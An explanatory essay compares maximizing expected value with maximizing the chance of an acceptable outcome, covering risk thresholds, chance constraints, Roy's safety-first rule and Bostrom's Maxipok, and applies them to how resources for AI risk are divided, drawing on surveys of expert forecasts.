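# Maximizing the probability of an acceptable outcome versus maximizing expected value in prioritizing AI risk

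## Choosing by expected value and choosing by a target

Prioritizing AI risk means deciding how to divide limited money, skilled people and political attention among the ways advanced artificial intelligence could do enormous harm. One approach is to maximize expected value, which means estimating the probability and value of each option's possible outcomes, then choosing the option with the best probability-weighted total. The alternative is to choose by a target. This can mean defining an acceptable outcome and making it as likely as possible, or setting a limit on the chance of disaster and rejecting every option that exceeds it.

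In most decisions the two approaches lead to the same choice, because an option that makes disaster less likely usually also raises the expected value. They lead to different choices when one option has a higher best case but another is more likely to produce an acceptable outcome.

### What there is to divide

Some people try to prevent loss of control, meaning AI systems that act on aims of their own and that nobody can correct or shut down. Others work on preventing misuse, such as someone using a capable AI to build a biological weapon or launch a cyberattack. A third group works on the institutions of the world after advanced AI arrives, including who holds power and on what terms. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article from the research group Forethought, gives examples of this third kind of work, such as spreading control over AI across several countries and companies, or writing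 reauthorization clauses into treaties on digital rights and space resources.

The pace of development is a fourth thing to work on. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They say that no such tools exist yet and that competition keeps any single company or country from slowing down alone.

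These jobs overlap. An agreement that slows the leading companies also gives researchers more time to work on control. But each grant, year of a researcher's time or hour with a senator goes to one job rather than another, and people in the field disagree about how to divide them. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit on existential security answered the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*. They rated whether each area should get more or less effort than it does now, on a scale from −2 to +2. Takeover by humans using AI, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state, scored +0.78. Takeover by misaligned AI (AI whose aims differ from the ones its makers intended) scored −0.14, although respondents who expected AI to be able to do nearly all jobs by 2032 leaned towards more effort there. One respondent wanted a slowdown or moratorium to be a separate category and to get much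 more effort.

Those averages are hard to interpret. A commenter on the results guessed that some respondents had treated the total as fixed, while others had voted to grow everything, and people only have to choose between problems if the total is fixed. We also can't tell from the scores how people were choosing. One respondent said their ratings mostly tracked which problems seemed most neglected, which is a useful rule of thumb but neither of the two rules above.

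### The rules in a small example

An outcome is one of the ways things could turn out once somebody has chosen. Its probability is a number from 0 to 1 for how likely it is, and its value is a number for how good it is. An option's expected value (EV) is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Take two options:

- Option A gives 10 with probability 0.9, and otherwise 0.
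- Option B gives 30 with probability 0.5, and otherwise 0.

A's expected value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. B's is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0 = 15, so someone who maximizes expected value takes B. They will get either 30 or nothing, and 15 is roughly what they would average if they could take B many times.

Now suppose an outcome is acceptable if its value is at least 5. This threshold is called the **target**. A reaches it with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.5, so someone who wants the best chance of an acceptable outcome chooses A. B's 30 counts no more than A's 10, because both meet the target. If the target were 20 instead, A couldn't reach it, and B would again be the better choice.

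A **risk threshold** is the highest probability of a stated harm that a rule allows. It is easily confused with a target because people call both "thresholds", but a target is an amount of value, which is 5 in this example. Suppose the stated harm is ending up with nothing and the risk threshold is 0.2. A has a 0.1 chance of that harm and passes. B has a 0.5 chance and fails, however large its prize. A risk threshold doesn't always settle the choice. At 0.6 both options pass, and the chooser needs another rule, perhaps expected value, to decide between them. At 0.05 neither passes.

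So far the numbers 10 and 30 have measured value itself, so 30 is three times as good as 10. Often the numbers available are amounts of something, such as dollars, and the second million does less for a person than the first. Utility measures how much an outcome is worth to the chooser, and it needn't rise in proportion to the amount. If utility is the square root of the amount, A's expected utility is 0.9 × √10, about 2.85, and B's is 0.5 × √30, about 2.74. A now has the higher expected utility, though the calculation uses no target. So we can't tell just from someone's choice of A whether they are using a target or maximizing an expectation that puts less weight on each extra unit.

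Real assessments of AI risk can also rank risks differently by average severity than by the probability of crossing a threshold. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and revise. In late 2025, the 272 experts divided their probabilities for 24 AI risks among five levels of severity. The highest, "catastrophic", meant harm on the order of more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years. Competition among AI developers and states had a slightly higher average severity than power centralization (3.49 against 3.47) but a lower probability of catastrophe (16.6% against 18.0%). The error ranges overlap too much for this particular reversal to be meaningful, but such reversals can happen for the same reason as with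 A and B, because an average depends on the whole spread of outcomes while the probability of crossing a threshold depends only on the outcomes beyond it.

Saeri and colleagues also appeal to both kinds of rule. They open with ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, which in their account advises ranking risks by likelihood-weighted impact and allocating effort in proportion to expected harm. This is roughly expected-value reasoning, although an extra dollar doesn't always prevent the most harm where expected harm is largest. Later they apply a risk threshold, observing that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would count as "intolerable" under many risk-governance frameworks. Neil Thompson, one of the study's leaders, made the same comparison in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), saying that the nuclear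 power and aviation industries would not accept such odds.

The experts put 18 of the 24 risks above that 10% line if organizations and governments carry on as they are, and five above it if they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. In the second case, inequality and unemployment stays above the line at 11%, while AI misalignment drops below it at 9%. Saeri and colleagues call 10% a descriptive reference level and warn that small changes in how they worded the severity scale could move a risk across it. Using 10% as a hard limit would mean treating inequality and unemployment quite differently from AI misalignment because of a gap of two percentage points.

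### How far apart the experts are

An **existential catastrophe**, the outcome that dominates arguments about AI priorities, is human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A million deaths would be horrific but would fall far short of this. People could survive an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* includes the case where a misaligned superintelligence takes over, creates a future of almost no value and keeps some humans around, much as humans conserve giant pandas. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, is to maximize the probability of avoiding any existential catastrophe.

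AI experts disagree about how likely human extinction is. The question briefly became front-page news in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at the AI company Anthropic working on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend), publicly backed a colleague who had resigned in protest and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) cited his figure alongside the 10–20% that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, has given for extinction caused by AI. A few weeks later, Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun, another pioneer and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, professed "zero concerns" about it. All three know the technology well, so their disagreement can't come from ignorance of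 the basics.

Other warnings are alarming but include no probability that could be used in an expected-value calculation. For example, Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board, saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

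Surveys are more systematic, but they don't converge either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts that a panel gave between 19 May and 10 June 2026 about a catastrophe, caused by AI, in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10% if it is rapid. Much of the disagreement about danger therefore comes from disagreement about how fast AI will progress. The forecasters also disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into adopting protective rules before a larger one could kill a tenth of humanity.

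In the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, the 59 respondents gave a median chance of 25% that humanity would go extinct or be permanently disempowered before 2100, from any cause. Individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The organizers acknowledge that most people who attend such a summit have already decided that the risk is worth devoting their careers to. A commenter pointed to a much wider spread in an earlier forecasting tournament among specialists and forecasters with strong track records. Its 5th and 95th percentiles for extinction from AI by 2100 were about one in a million and 37%, even after excluding seven people who answered exactly zero.

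Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that gives a different impression again. The team asked AI researchers in general what worried them most about AI. Of 3,718 answers, about 3% named existential risk, and malicious use came top with about 11%. But these figures count leading worries, so they are weak evidence of how likely researchers think extinction is. A researcher who puts extinction at 5% could still worry more about fraud and propaganda.

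Some of the spread comes from people answering different questions. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that "doom" means literal extinction to some people and something broader to others. A ten-year forecast also isn't comparable with one that runs to 2100. Clearer definitions would reduce the spread but not eliminate it, because the tournament's forecasters disagreed even though they were all estimating extinction from AI over the same period.

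### Why the rule could matter here

Two officials might put the chance of extinction from AI at 10% and 1%. With about eight billion people alive, a program that cuts the risk by a tenth of its current level would save an expected 80 million lives by the first official's estimate and 8 million by the second's. Both might well fund it, because the stakes are high enough to justify it despite their tenfold disagreement about the odds. But if the risk threshold for going ahead with a new generation of AI is 5%, the first official has to forbid the new generation and the second may allow it.

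Disputed probabilities can also affect the choice by expected value but not the choice by a target. Suppose two advisers put option B's chance of success at 0.2 and 0.5. B has a higher expected value than option A whenever that chance is above 0.3, so the advisers will disagree if they maximize expected value. With a target of 5, both will choose A, because B would need a chance above 0.9 to beat it. They could still disagree about whether 5 is the right target. How much the dispute about probabilities matters therefore depends on the rule and on the disputed values.

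After an ordinary accident, people learn something, compensate the victims and try again, and over many decisions good and bad luck tend to even out. Extinction is permanent, so none of this can happen afterward. Someone who maximizes expected value can count extinction as a very large loss that includes everything the future would have held. Someone who favors a risk threshold is more likely to treat its permanence as a reason to cap its probability directly.

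Both of these people need probabilities, and Axios says that no scientific method exists for determining the odds that AI kills everyone. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, start from an older textbook distinction between decisions under "risk", where the probabilities are known, and decisions under "uncertainty", where they are completely unknown or even meaningless. Under **deep uncertainty**, the evidence does not determine a single set of probabilities or a single model, or the parties cannot agree on one. Forecasts of AI catastrophe fit this description well. Some analysts respond with robust satisficing, which means looking for an option that is good enough across the widest range of plausible futures rather than the best option. Others make their best guess at the probabilities and maximize expected value anyway.

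## How maximizing the probability of reaching a target works

Robust satisficing, which Mogensen and Thorstad examine, suits people who have no probabilities they trust. Someone who does have probabilities, even if they are only a best guess, can write the probability-of-success rule in one line. Let V be the value that an option turns out to have, and let t be the target. Then choose the option with the highest

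P(V ≥ t),

which is the probability that V is at least t.

This rule conflicts with maximizing expected value, as options A and B showed. It is consistent with expected-utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, which people often confuse with maximizing expected value.

### A utility function with one step

Expected-utility theory starts from a few axioms about consistent preferences. Anyone who obeys them provably chooses as if maximizing E[u(V)], the probability-weighted average of some utility function u. The axioms leave open what people should want. Two of them matter here. Independence means that if you prefer X to Y, you should also prefer a coin toss between X and Z to a coin toss between Y and Z. Continuity means that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, a gamble on X with a small enough chance of Z is still better than Y.

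Nothing in these axioms requires utility to rise smoothly with value. Suppose it jumps once, at the target:

u(v) = 1 if v ≥ t, and u(v) = 0 if v < t.

The expected utility of an option is then

E[u(V)] = 1 × P(V ≥ t) + 0 × P(V < t) = P(V ≥ t).

So someone who maximizes the probability of reaching a target is maximizing expected utility, with a utility function that has a single step.

Critics therefore have to argue that this person cares about the wrong thing, not that the person is inconsistent. If 30 is three times as good as 10, a utility function that treats them as equal leaves out something important. That seems right for most decisions, but it is a claim about values that doesn't follow from the axioms. Maximizing expected value also needs a further premise, because the axioms don't require u(v) = v.

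*Success Maximization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents a version of the rule as an alternative to expected-utility theory for people who are unsure which moral theory is correct. Each theory has its own definition of success. For each action, you multiply the chance of succeeding under each definition by the probability that the definition is right, and add up the results. A commenter replied with essentially the derivation above. If each theory assigns a utility of 1 to acceptable outcomes and 0 to the rest, the total is an ordinary expected utility with an upper limit.

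Another commenter raised a problem that is harder to fix. Some moral theories have no natural line between okay and not okay, and where someone draws it affects how much influence the theory has. If the line is very lenient, nearly every action counts as a success, so the theory adds about the same amount to every action's score and barely affects the choice.

### When nobody knows exactly where the target is

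In *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, Bordley and LiCalzi (2000) contrast a government contractor, who often has an exact specification to meet, with a commercial firm, whose target is uncertain because it can only guess what its customers will require. If T is the firm's target, the cumulative distribution function F(x) is the probability that T is x or lower. F never falls as x rises, and it runs from 0 to 1.

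If an option turns out to be worth x, it is good enough with probability F(x). To get the overall chance of success, average F(x) over the values the option might have:

P(V ≥ T) = Σ P(V = x) × F(x) = E[F(V)].

This is an expected utility with F in place of u. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, derived it for gambles with given probabilities, and Bordley and LiCalzi extended it to cases where the probabilities are the chooser's own judgments.

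The result also works in reverse. If a utility function never falls as outcomes improve and has a lowest and a highest value, you can rescale it to run from 0 to 1. Given a technical condition about jumps, it then has all the properties of a cumulative distribution function. So you can describe anyone with such a utility function as pursuing a target whose position they are unsure of. Bordley and LiCalzi conclude that nobody could tell from a person's choices whether they were maximizing expected utility or the chance of meeting an uncertain target, and that choosing between the two descriptions is a matter of convenience.

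Suppose option A has a 0.9 chance of 10, option B has a 0.5 chance of 30, and the target is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 30, so that F(x) = x/30. A then succeeds with probability 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3, and B with probability 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are their expected values, 9 and 15, divided by 30. When the target is equally likely to be anywhere in this range, maximizing the probability of reaching it is therefore the same as maximizing expected value. Now suppose the target is either 5, with probability q, or 20. A succeeds with probability 0.9q and B with probability 0.5, so A is the better choice if q is above 5/9, or about 56%.

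The shape of F also determines how someone treats risk. If low targets are more likely than high ones, F rises steeply at first and then flattens out, like a risk-averse person's utility function. If the target is probably close to what the person already has, F is S-shaped, and the person is cautious about gains but gambles to avoid losses, a pattern Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in their prospect theory. Castagnoli and Li Calzi offer three accounts of what the uncertain target might represent, but admit that none completely convinces them.

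This makes targets easier to defend but also less distinctive. Unlike other ways of maximizing expected utility, the probability-of-success rule requires certainty that the cutoff is at exactly t. Anyone who doubts this should replace the sudden jump in utility at t with a gradual rise, and with enough doubt they end up close to maximizing expected value.

The derivation assumes that T is independent of V, which can be false. Bordley and LiCalzi imagine two share portfolios that pay the same nominal return, one when inflation is high and the other when it is low. If the investor's target is to afford a certain standard of living, that return could be enough when inflation is low but too little when it is high, so it has no single utility. Setting a separate target for each inflation rate solves the problem, as does measuring both the returns and the target in real terms. People also raise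 their targets when offered something promising. If the target changes with the option being considered, the rule may no longer be a form of expected utility.

In the extreme case, the target is whatever the rival option delivers. The economist Paul Samuelson's *Risk and Uncertainty* shows that choosing, out of any two options, the one that will more probably leave you better off can make your preferences run in a circle. Here is a simple case, with three independent options that each have three equally likely results:

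- X gives 2, 4 or 9.
- Y gives 1, 6 or 8.
- Z gives 3, 5 or 7.

X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each with probability 5/9. Ranking options by their probability of reaching a fixed target can't produce such a circle, because each option gets a single score. With a target of 6, the score is 2/3 for Y and 1/3 for each of the other two.

### Roy's safety-first rule

In 1952 the economist A. D. Roy proposed that investors should make disaster as unlikely as possible, rather than maximize expected utility. *Safety Third* (Pav, 2015) quotes his remark that a man seeking advice "will not be grateful for the suggestion that he maximise expected utility".

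Let X be an investment's return and r₀ the return that would be disastrous. Roy aims to minimize P(X ≤ r₀), which is the same as maximizing the chance of doing better than r₀. This is the probability-of-success rule with a low target. Investors rarely know the whole distribution of X, but they may have estimates of its mean μ and its standard deviation σ, which measures how widely returns spread around the mean.

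Roy got around this with Chebyshev's inequality. Whatever shape a distribution has, the chance of landing k or more standard deviations from the mean, in either direction, is at most 1/k². The disastrous return is (μ − r₀)/σ standard deviations below the mean, assuming that the mean is above it. Putting that in for k gives

P(X ≤ r₀) ≤ (σ / (μ − r₀))².

To make this upper limit as low as possible, the investor picks the investment with the highest (μ − r₀)/σ. People in finance now call this quantity the Sharpe ratio, after William Sharpe, who described it 14 years after Roy.

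The limit is very loose. For example, if the mean return is 8% and the standard deviation is 2 percentage points, a return of 2% is three standard deviations below the mean. If disaster is a return of 2% or less, Chebyshev's inequality shows that its probability is at most 1/9, or about 11%. If returns follow a bell curve, the actual probability is about 0.1%.

Reducing the limit on the probability of disaster also doesn't guarantee a lower probability. Pav takes an investment with a mean return of 0.1% and a standard deviation of 1%, and adds a one-in-10,000 chance of a 25% bonus. The bonus can't make disaster more likely. But it increases the standard deviation proportionally more than the mean, so the ratio falls from 0.1 to about 0.099 (taking r₀ as zero), and an investor who followed the ratio would turn down the bonus. The approximation is at fault, and Pav's remedy is to use the probability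 of disaster itself.

### Chance constraints

Roy's investor minimizes the chance of disaster whatever the cost in expected returns. A **chance constraint** instead fixes how much risk is tolerable and then looks for the highest expected value:

maximize E[V], subject to P(V < s) ≤ α.

Here, s is the level below which the outcome counts as harmful, and α is the risk threshold. *Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) introduced the method with an industrial planning problem. Their follow-up, *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (1963), describes it as permitting constraint violations "up to specified probability limits". The numerical safety limits used in industries such as nuclear power can serve as α.

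A small farm-planning problem shows how much such a constraint can reduce expected income. Atwood, Watts and Helmers (1985), in *Safety-First Models Based on Sample Statistics*, looked for the best mix of six activities, using ten observations of what each had earned. With no limit on risk, the best plan had an expected income of $161,088. Allowing at most a 10% chance of an income below $90,000 reduced that to $159,621, and raising the floor to $95,000 reduced it to $154,074. Raising the floor by about 6% therefore made the loss of expected income nearly five times as large.

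In the farm example, the method produced the same plan whether the risk threshold was 10%, 5% or zero, because ten observations are too few to distinguish between those probabilities. Nobody can tell whether a plan meets a strict limit without some way to estimate probabilities that small.

### Gambling to reach a target

Suppose the target is 10, and the choice is between a sure 9 and a 5% chance of 10 (otherwise 0). The sure 9 can't reach the target, so maximizing the probability of success means choosing the 5% chance. The expected value of that choice is 0.5, while the sure option's is 9. Choosing the 5% chance is absurd unless 9 is useless in that situation.

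The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied this kind of behavior in a classic book on gambling, which Siegrist retells in *How to Gamble If You Must*. A gambler bets repeatedly at even money until she reaches a target sum or goes broke. If the game is unfair to her, her best strategy for reaching the target is "bold play", which means betting everything she has each time, or just enough to reach the target if that is less.

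Say she has $50, needs $100 and is betting on red at an American roulette wheel, where red wins 18 times out of 38. If she stakes it all at once, she succeeds 47% of the time. If she bets a dollar at a time, her chance is about 0.5% by Siegrist's formula, because she has to make a very large number of bets and the house takes an average cut of each. Both strategies lower her expected wealth, so someone maximizing expected money would keep the $50 and have no chance of reaching $100.

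In a favorable game, by contrast, small bets give the gambler a better chance of reaching her target. If she has $10, wants $20, and has a 60% chance of winning each bet, a single $10 bet succeeds 60% of the time, while a series of $1 bets succeeds about 98% of the time. If the casino allows bets of any size, she can bring her chance of success as close to 100% as she likes by making her bets small enough.

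Someone following the probability-of-success rule will therefore be careful when the target is within easy reach and reckless when it isn't, even though their utility function hasn't changed. This makes it misleading to call the rule cautious. Browne (1999), in *The Risks and Rewards of Minimizing Shortfall Probability*, examined investors who pursue a goal this way over many periods and found attractive features but also "substantial investment risk". Pav suggests that some fund managers behave like this, trying to beat their benchmark over the next month because they fear clients will withdraw their money. A manager who is well behind near the end of the month has a reason to gamble, and most of any loss would fall on the clients.

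### Small misses and huge ones

A step function gives every miss the same utility. With a target of 5, compare these:

- 5 with probability 0.90, otherwise 4.
- 5 with probability 0.91, otherwise −1,000.

The probability-of-success rule selects the option that might lose 1,000 because it is one percentage point more likely to reach the target. The rule also gives no weight to gains above the target, so a certain payoff of 5 ties with a certain payoff of 500. Breaking exact ties by expected value would favor the 500, but in all other cases the slightest difference in probability would still outweigh any gain.

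Pav notes that Roy's rule, like Value at Risk, ignores how severe an unacceptable loss is. Value at Risk is a banking measure of the loss an investment will exceed only with some small probability. Neither reliably encourages people to diversify. Suppose two projects each have an independent 4% chance of losing all the money in them, and losing up to 40% of the total is acceptable. Putting everything into one project gives a 4% chance of an unacceptable loss. Splitting the money equally raises that chance to 7.8%, because either failure loses half the total. But splitting also cuts the chance of losing everything from 4% to 0.16%, and most people would gladly split the money for that reason.

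Economists can keep a target and still count the size of a miss. Atwood and colleagues do this with the "lower partial moment", a measure they take from Peter Fishburn. Each outcome x below the target t counts as its shortfall, t − x, raised to some power a, and outcomes that reach the target count as zero. The measure is the average of these values, weighted by probability. With a = 1 it is the average shortfall, which is 0.1 for the option that might give 4 and about 90 for the option that might lose 1,000. With a = 2, large misses get extra weight. With a = 0, every miss counts as 1, so the measure is just the probability of missing the target.

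### The coin toss

Chance constraints have a different problem, which is that they can lead to inconsistent choices. Suppose the limit on the chance of catastrophe is 1%, and there are two plans. The fast plan has a 1.5% chance of catastrophe and an expected value of 100. The slow plan has no chance of catastrophe and an expected value of 90. The fast plan exceeds the limit, so we must choose the slow plan.

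Now suppose the chosen plan goes ahead only if a coin lands heads. If it lands tails, everyone gets a safe result worth 50, whichever plan was chosen. The fast plan's chance of catastrophe is now 0.75%, so it passes, and it is chosen because its expected value is 75, against 70 for the slow plan. The coin toss changes both plans in the same way but reverses the choice between them, which the independence axiom rules out.

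If the coin lands heads, the fast plan's risk is 1.5% again, so someone who reapplies the limit at that point has to abandon the plan they just chose, although they have learned nothing new about either plan. Anyone who wants approval for a risky project could also easily exploit the limit by asking early, while there is still a good chance that the project will never go ahead.

The probability-of-success rule doesn't have this problem. A coin toss halves the difference between two options' chances of success but can't reverse it.

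Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, makes the general point that no utility function can represent a chance constraint with a fixed α. It violates continuity as well as independence, since no increase in expected wealth, however large, can make up for exceeding the limit by a hair. Arzac also gives an example with three portfolios:

| Chance of ruin | Expected wealth |
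|---|---|
| 35% | 0.89 |
| 55% | 0.97 |
| 75% | 1.12 |

An investor with a risk threshold of 55% picks the middle portfolio. But tossing a coin to choose between the other two would give the same 55% chance of ruin and a higher expected wealth, 1.005. If the coin toss is better than the middle portfolio, at least one of the other two portfolios must be better too. So a consistent investor who cares only about expected wealth and the chance of ruin would never pick the middle one, whatever their attitude to ruin.

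Arzac's alternative is to put a price on ruin. Choose the option with the highest

E[V] − k × P(V < s),

where k is a fixed penalty for falling below s. This is an expected utility. The utility function is a straight line with a drop of k at the survival level, so it combines expected value with a step. In the example of the two plans, the slow one is better if k is more than about 667, and that stays true with or without the coin toss. The cost is that somebody now has to defend a value for k, whereas a limit of 1% at least looks as if it needs no such judgment.

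Some people would rather give up the independence axiom. Clark's *Allais Paradox* reports the view of the French economist Maurice Allais, the axiom's best-known opponent, that prudent people begin by fixing a maximum loss they don't want to exceed in any case. Another defense is to apply the limit to each plan once it is under way, ignoring any earlier coin toss. That solves the coin-toss problem, but it would let a developer split a project into ten steps with a 0.5% risk each. Every step would pass a 1% limit, while the whole project would have a risk of about 4.9%. A risk threshold therefore means little unless it specifies what it covers and over what period.

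Operations researchers have also criticized chance-constrained programming. *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, a 1981 article in *Management Science*, compares it with models that include the actions people can take after things go wrong and what those actions cost. The article calls chance-constrained programming "seriously deficient as a modeling technique" and finds little evidence that people use it with the necessary care.

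### Putting survival first

If a fixed penalty on ruin seems too weak, one could keep raising it. Kirk (2026), in *Continuation—Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure*, studies what happens as the penalty grows without limit. In that limit, strategies rank first by their chance of survival, and by performance only when those chances are equal.

Kirk also argues that we should rank strategies this way even if we don't assume a special preference for survival. If failure permanently ends the game, there are no later payoffs to average. Any number an analyst assigns to them is arbitrary, so a sound evaluation shouldn't depend on it.

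The premise is reasonable, but it doesn't imply that survival should come first. An alternative is to score each strategy by multiplying its chance of survival by its average payoff if it survives. This score also ignores anything the analyst fills in after failure, and it ranks strategies with equal chances of survival by their performance. But it allows trade-offs between survival and payoff. A 99% chance of surviving with a payoff of 100 scores 99, which beats certain survival with a payoff of 90. Kirk's proof needs a further condition that, as written, contradicts its conclusion, because it treats two strategies as equally good if they do equally well when they survive, even if one survives far more often.

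Putting survival first is therefore a preference, and an extreme one, because a one-in-a-billion improvement in the chance of survival would outweigh everything else. In Kirk's version, surviving the first period also takes priority over surviving later ones. A strategy with a 99.1% chance of surviving the first period and no chance of surviving the second would rank above one with a 99.0% chance of surviving the first and complete safety afterward, which hardly anyone who cares about survival would want.

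### Where a step is the right shape

A step utility is exactly right when a near miss is as bad as a total failure and a narrow success is as good as a huge one. The clearest case is a contest with a single prize, such as an election. A candidate who wins by one vote gets the same office as one who wins by a million, and the loser gets nothing whatever the margin. If the candidates care only about holding the office, they should maximize their chance of winning, and one who is far behind should try something risky, as in the roulette example.

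Survival can work the same way. Chen's *On optimality of bold play for primitive casinos* considers a gambler who survives only if he reaches a target sum. If he needs 10, a sure 9 is useless to him and the 5% chance is his best option. Poor farmers face a milder version. Roumasset (2023) argues in *Lexicographic Ordering and Loss Aversion among Low-Income Farmers* that expected-utility theory needs highly restrictive assumptions to describe their choices, and proposes a safety-first model instead. But a family with enough rice to live on would still like more, so a step followed by a slope fits them better than a pure step.

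With solvency, whether the size of the shortfall matters depends on whose utility we mean. A manager who will lose the company in any bankruptcy may not care how large the debts are when it fails, but the creditors do, because they might get back 90 cents on the dollar or only 10.

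## Bostrom's rule: maximize the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe

Nick Bostrom's Maxipok is a probability-of-success rule that counts every future without existential catastrophe as "OK", whether it is wonderful or mediocre. But Bostrom started from expected value rather than from a utility function with a step in it. He argued that people who maximize expected value and care about the far future should act almost as if avoiding existential catastrophe were all that mattered.

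### Why safety outweighs speed

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) begins by estimating how many people the future could hold. He takes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, to contain about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, every second of delay in settling these stars loses more than ten trillion potential lives. If minds can also run on computers, the loss is about 10²⁹ lives per second.

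Whether this is a loss of value depends on ethical assumptions. Bostrom assumes that the lives would be worth living, that a life doesn't count for less because many others exist, and that it doesn't count for less because it is far in the future. He thinks the argument still holds if we relax the last two assumptions somewhat.

Reducing the risk of extinction matters more than developing technology quickly, because extinction would lose everything, while our choices could plausibly delay settlement by years or decades and galaxies last for billions of years. Bostrom estimates that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. For example, suppose that the future would produce the same value every year for a billion years. A delay of 10 million years would then lose 1% of the total, roughly what an extra percentage point of risk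 loses in expectation. A delay of 30 years would lose 0.000003%.

Bostrom concludes that utilitarians, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce, should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". He thinks they can simplify "Maximize expected aggregate utility!" to "Minimize existential risk!"

This conclusion depends on counting people who might never exist. On "person-affecting" views, our obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will exist, so extinction is bad because it cuts lives short, not because it prevents new ones. Bostrom puts that loss at about 40 years for each of the six billion people alive when he wrote, which is comparable to the harm from poverty, hunger and disease. If some people alive today could live long enough to benefit from settling space, someone with a person-affecting view would also have to balance safety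 against speed, since those people would die of old age during a long delay.

The argument has a gap even for utilitarians. In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, Beckstead (2013) questions the premise that reducing existential risk is the best way to protect humanity's potential. Bostrom had compared reducing risk only with speeding up technological development, and not with other lasting changes, such as changes in values or political institutions. Beckstead calls any lasting shift in how the future unfolds a "trajectory change", and treats preventing an existential catastrophe as one extreme example.

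Some of these other changes could be far too large to dismiss the way Bostrom dismisses delay. If the future lasts a billion years, permanently losing 5% of its value is as bad as a delay of 50 million years. Beckstead also points out that the biggest problem isn't always the best one to work on, because the best choice also depends on how much effort already goes into each problem and how much difference more effort would make.

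### The rule of thumb and the strong claim

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which Beckstead quotes, states the rule as "Maximize the probability of an 'OK outcome'". Bostrom offers this as a rule of thumb for people acting out of "an impersonal concern for humankind as a whole", so it isn't meant to settle what they owe their children or friends. Even within that scope, he calls reducing existential risk "a dominant consideration", which leaves room for other considerations.

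Bostrom defended the rule in an e-mail that Beckstead published with the post. He wrote that you can always make a principle more likely to be correct by weakening it, until you arrive at something like "maximize expected good". A philosopher could stop there, "having achieved perfect sterility", but nobody would have learned what to do. Maxipok is more useful because it identifies which feature of the future to look at.

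Bostrom also wrote that the idea of existential risk, and so Maxipok, is most useful if likely futures "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. If they are spread across a wide range, we need "a more complicated calculation". He added that Maxipok does not specify how to prevent catastrophes. Someone who follows it could fund asteroid defense, or better schools and governments if they thought that would prevent more catastrophes.

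*Beyond Existential Risk*, by William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, argues against a claim stronger than a rule of thumb. The claim is roughly that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best at reducing existential risk. "Near-best" could mean achieving 90% of the greatest possible impact, and "close to near-best" 88%. If the claim is true, someone making such a decision can consider only the actions that most reduce existential risk without missing a near-best one. They might still pick a bad action, because the claim doesn't imply that everything that greatly reduces existential risk is good overall.

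A single high-stakes counterexample refutes the strong claim but not a rule of thumb, because rules of thumb always have exceptions. To refute maxipok as a rule of thumb, we'd need to know how often it misleads people, how bad its mistakes are, and whether the same people would do better with a different rule. Maxipok has the practical advantage that governments with incompatible ideas of a good future might still agree not to end the world. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a short version of the MacAskill and Assadi article, nevertheless argues that the mistakes are a "fairly big deal", since people following the rule could miss good opportunities and sometimes do harm.

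### Splitting the gain into two parts

MacAskill and Assadi compare each action x with a baseline b, in which someone simply wastes the time or money they control. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if we avoid it. If a catastrophe is worth zero, the expected value of action x is PₓKₓ, and its gain over the baseline is

PₓKₓ − P_bK_b = (Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b).

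They call the first term on the right the action's "existential impact", the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The second term, the "trajectory impact", is the gain from making the future better if there is no catastrophe. Maxipok ranks actions by P alone, so it leaves out the second term.

In their counterexample, advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the ability to kill everyone, and a strong world government would reduce the risk of this happening in the coming century from 1% to zero. But choosing that government would also permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable at all later times.

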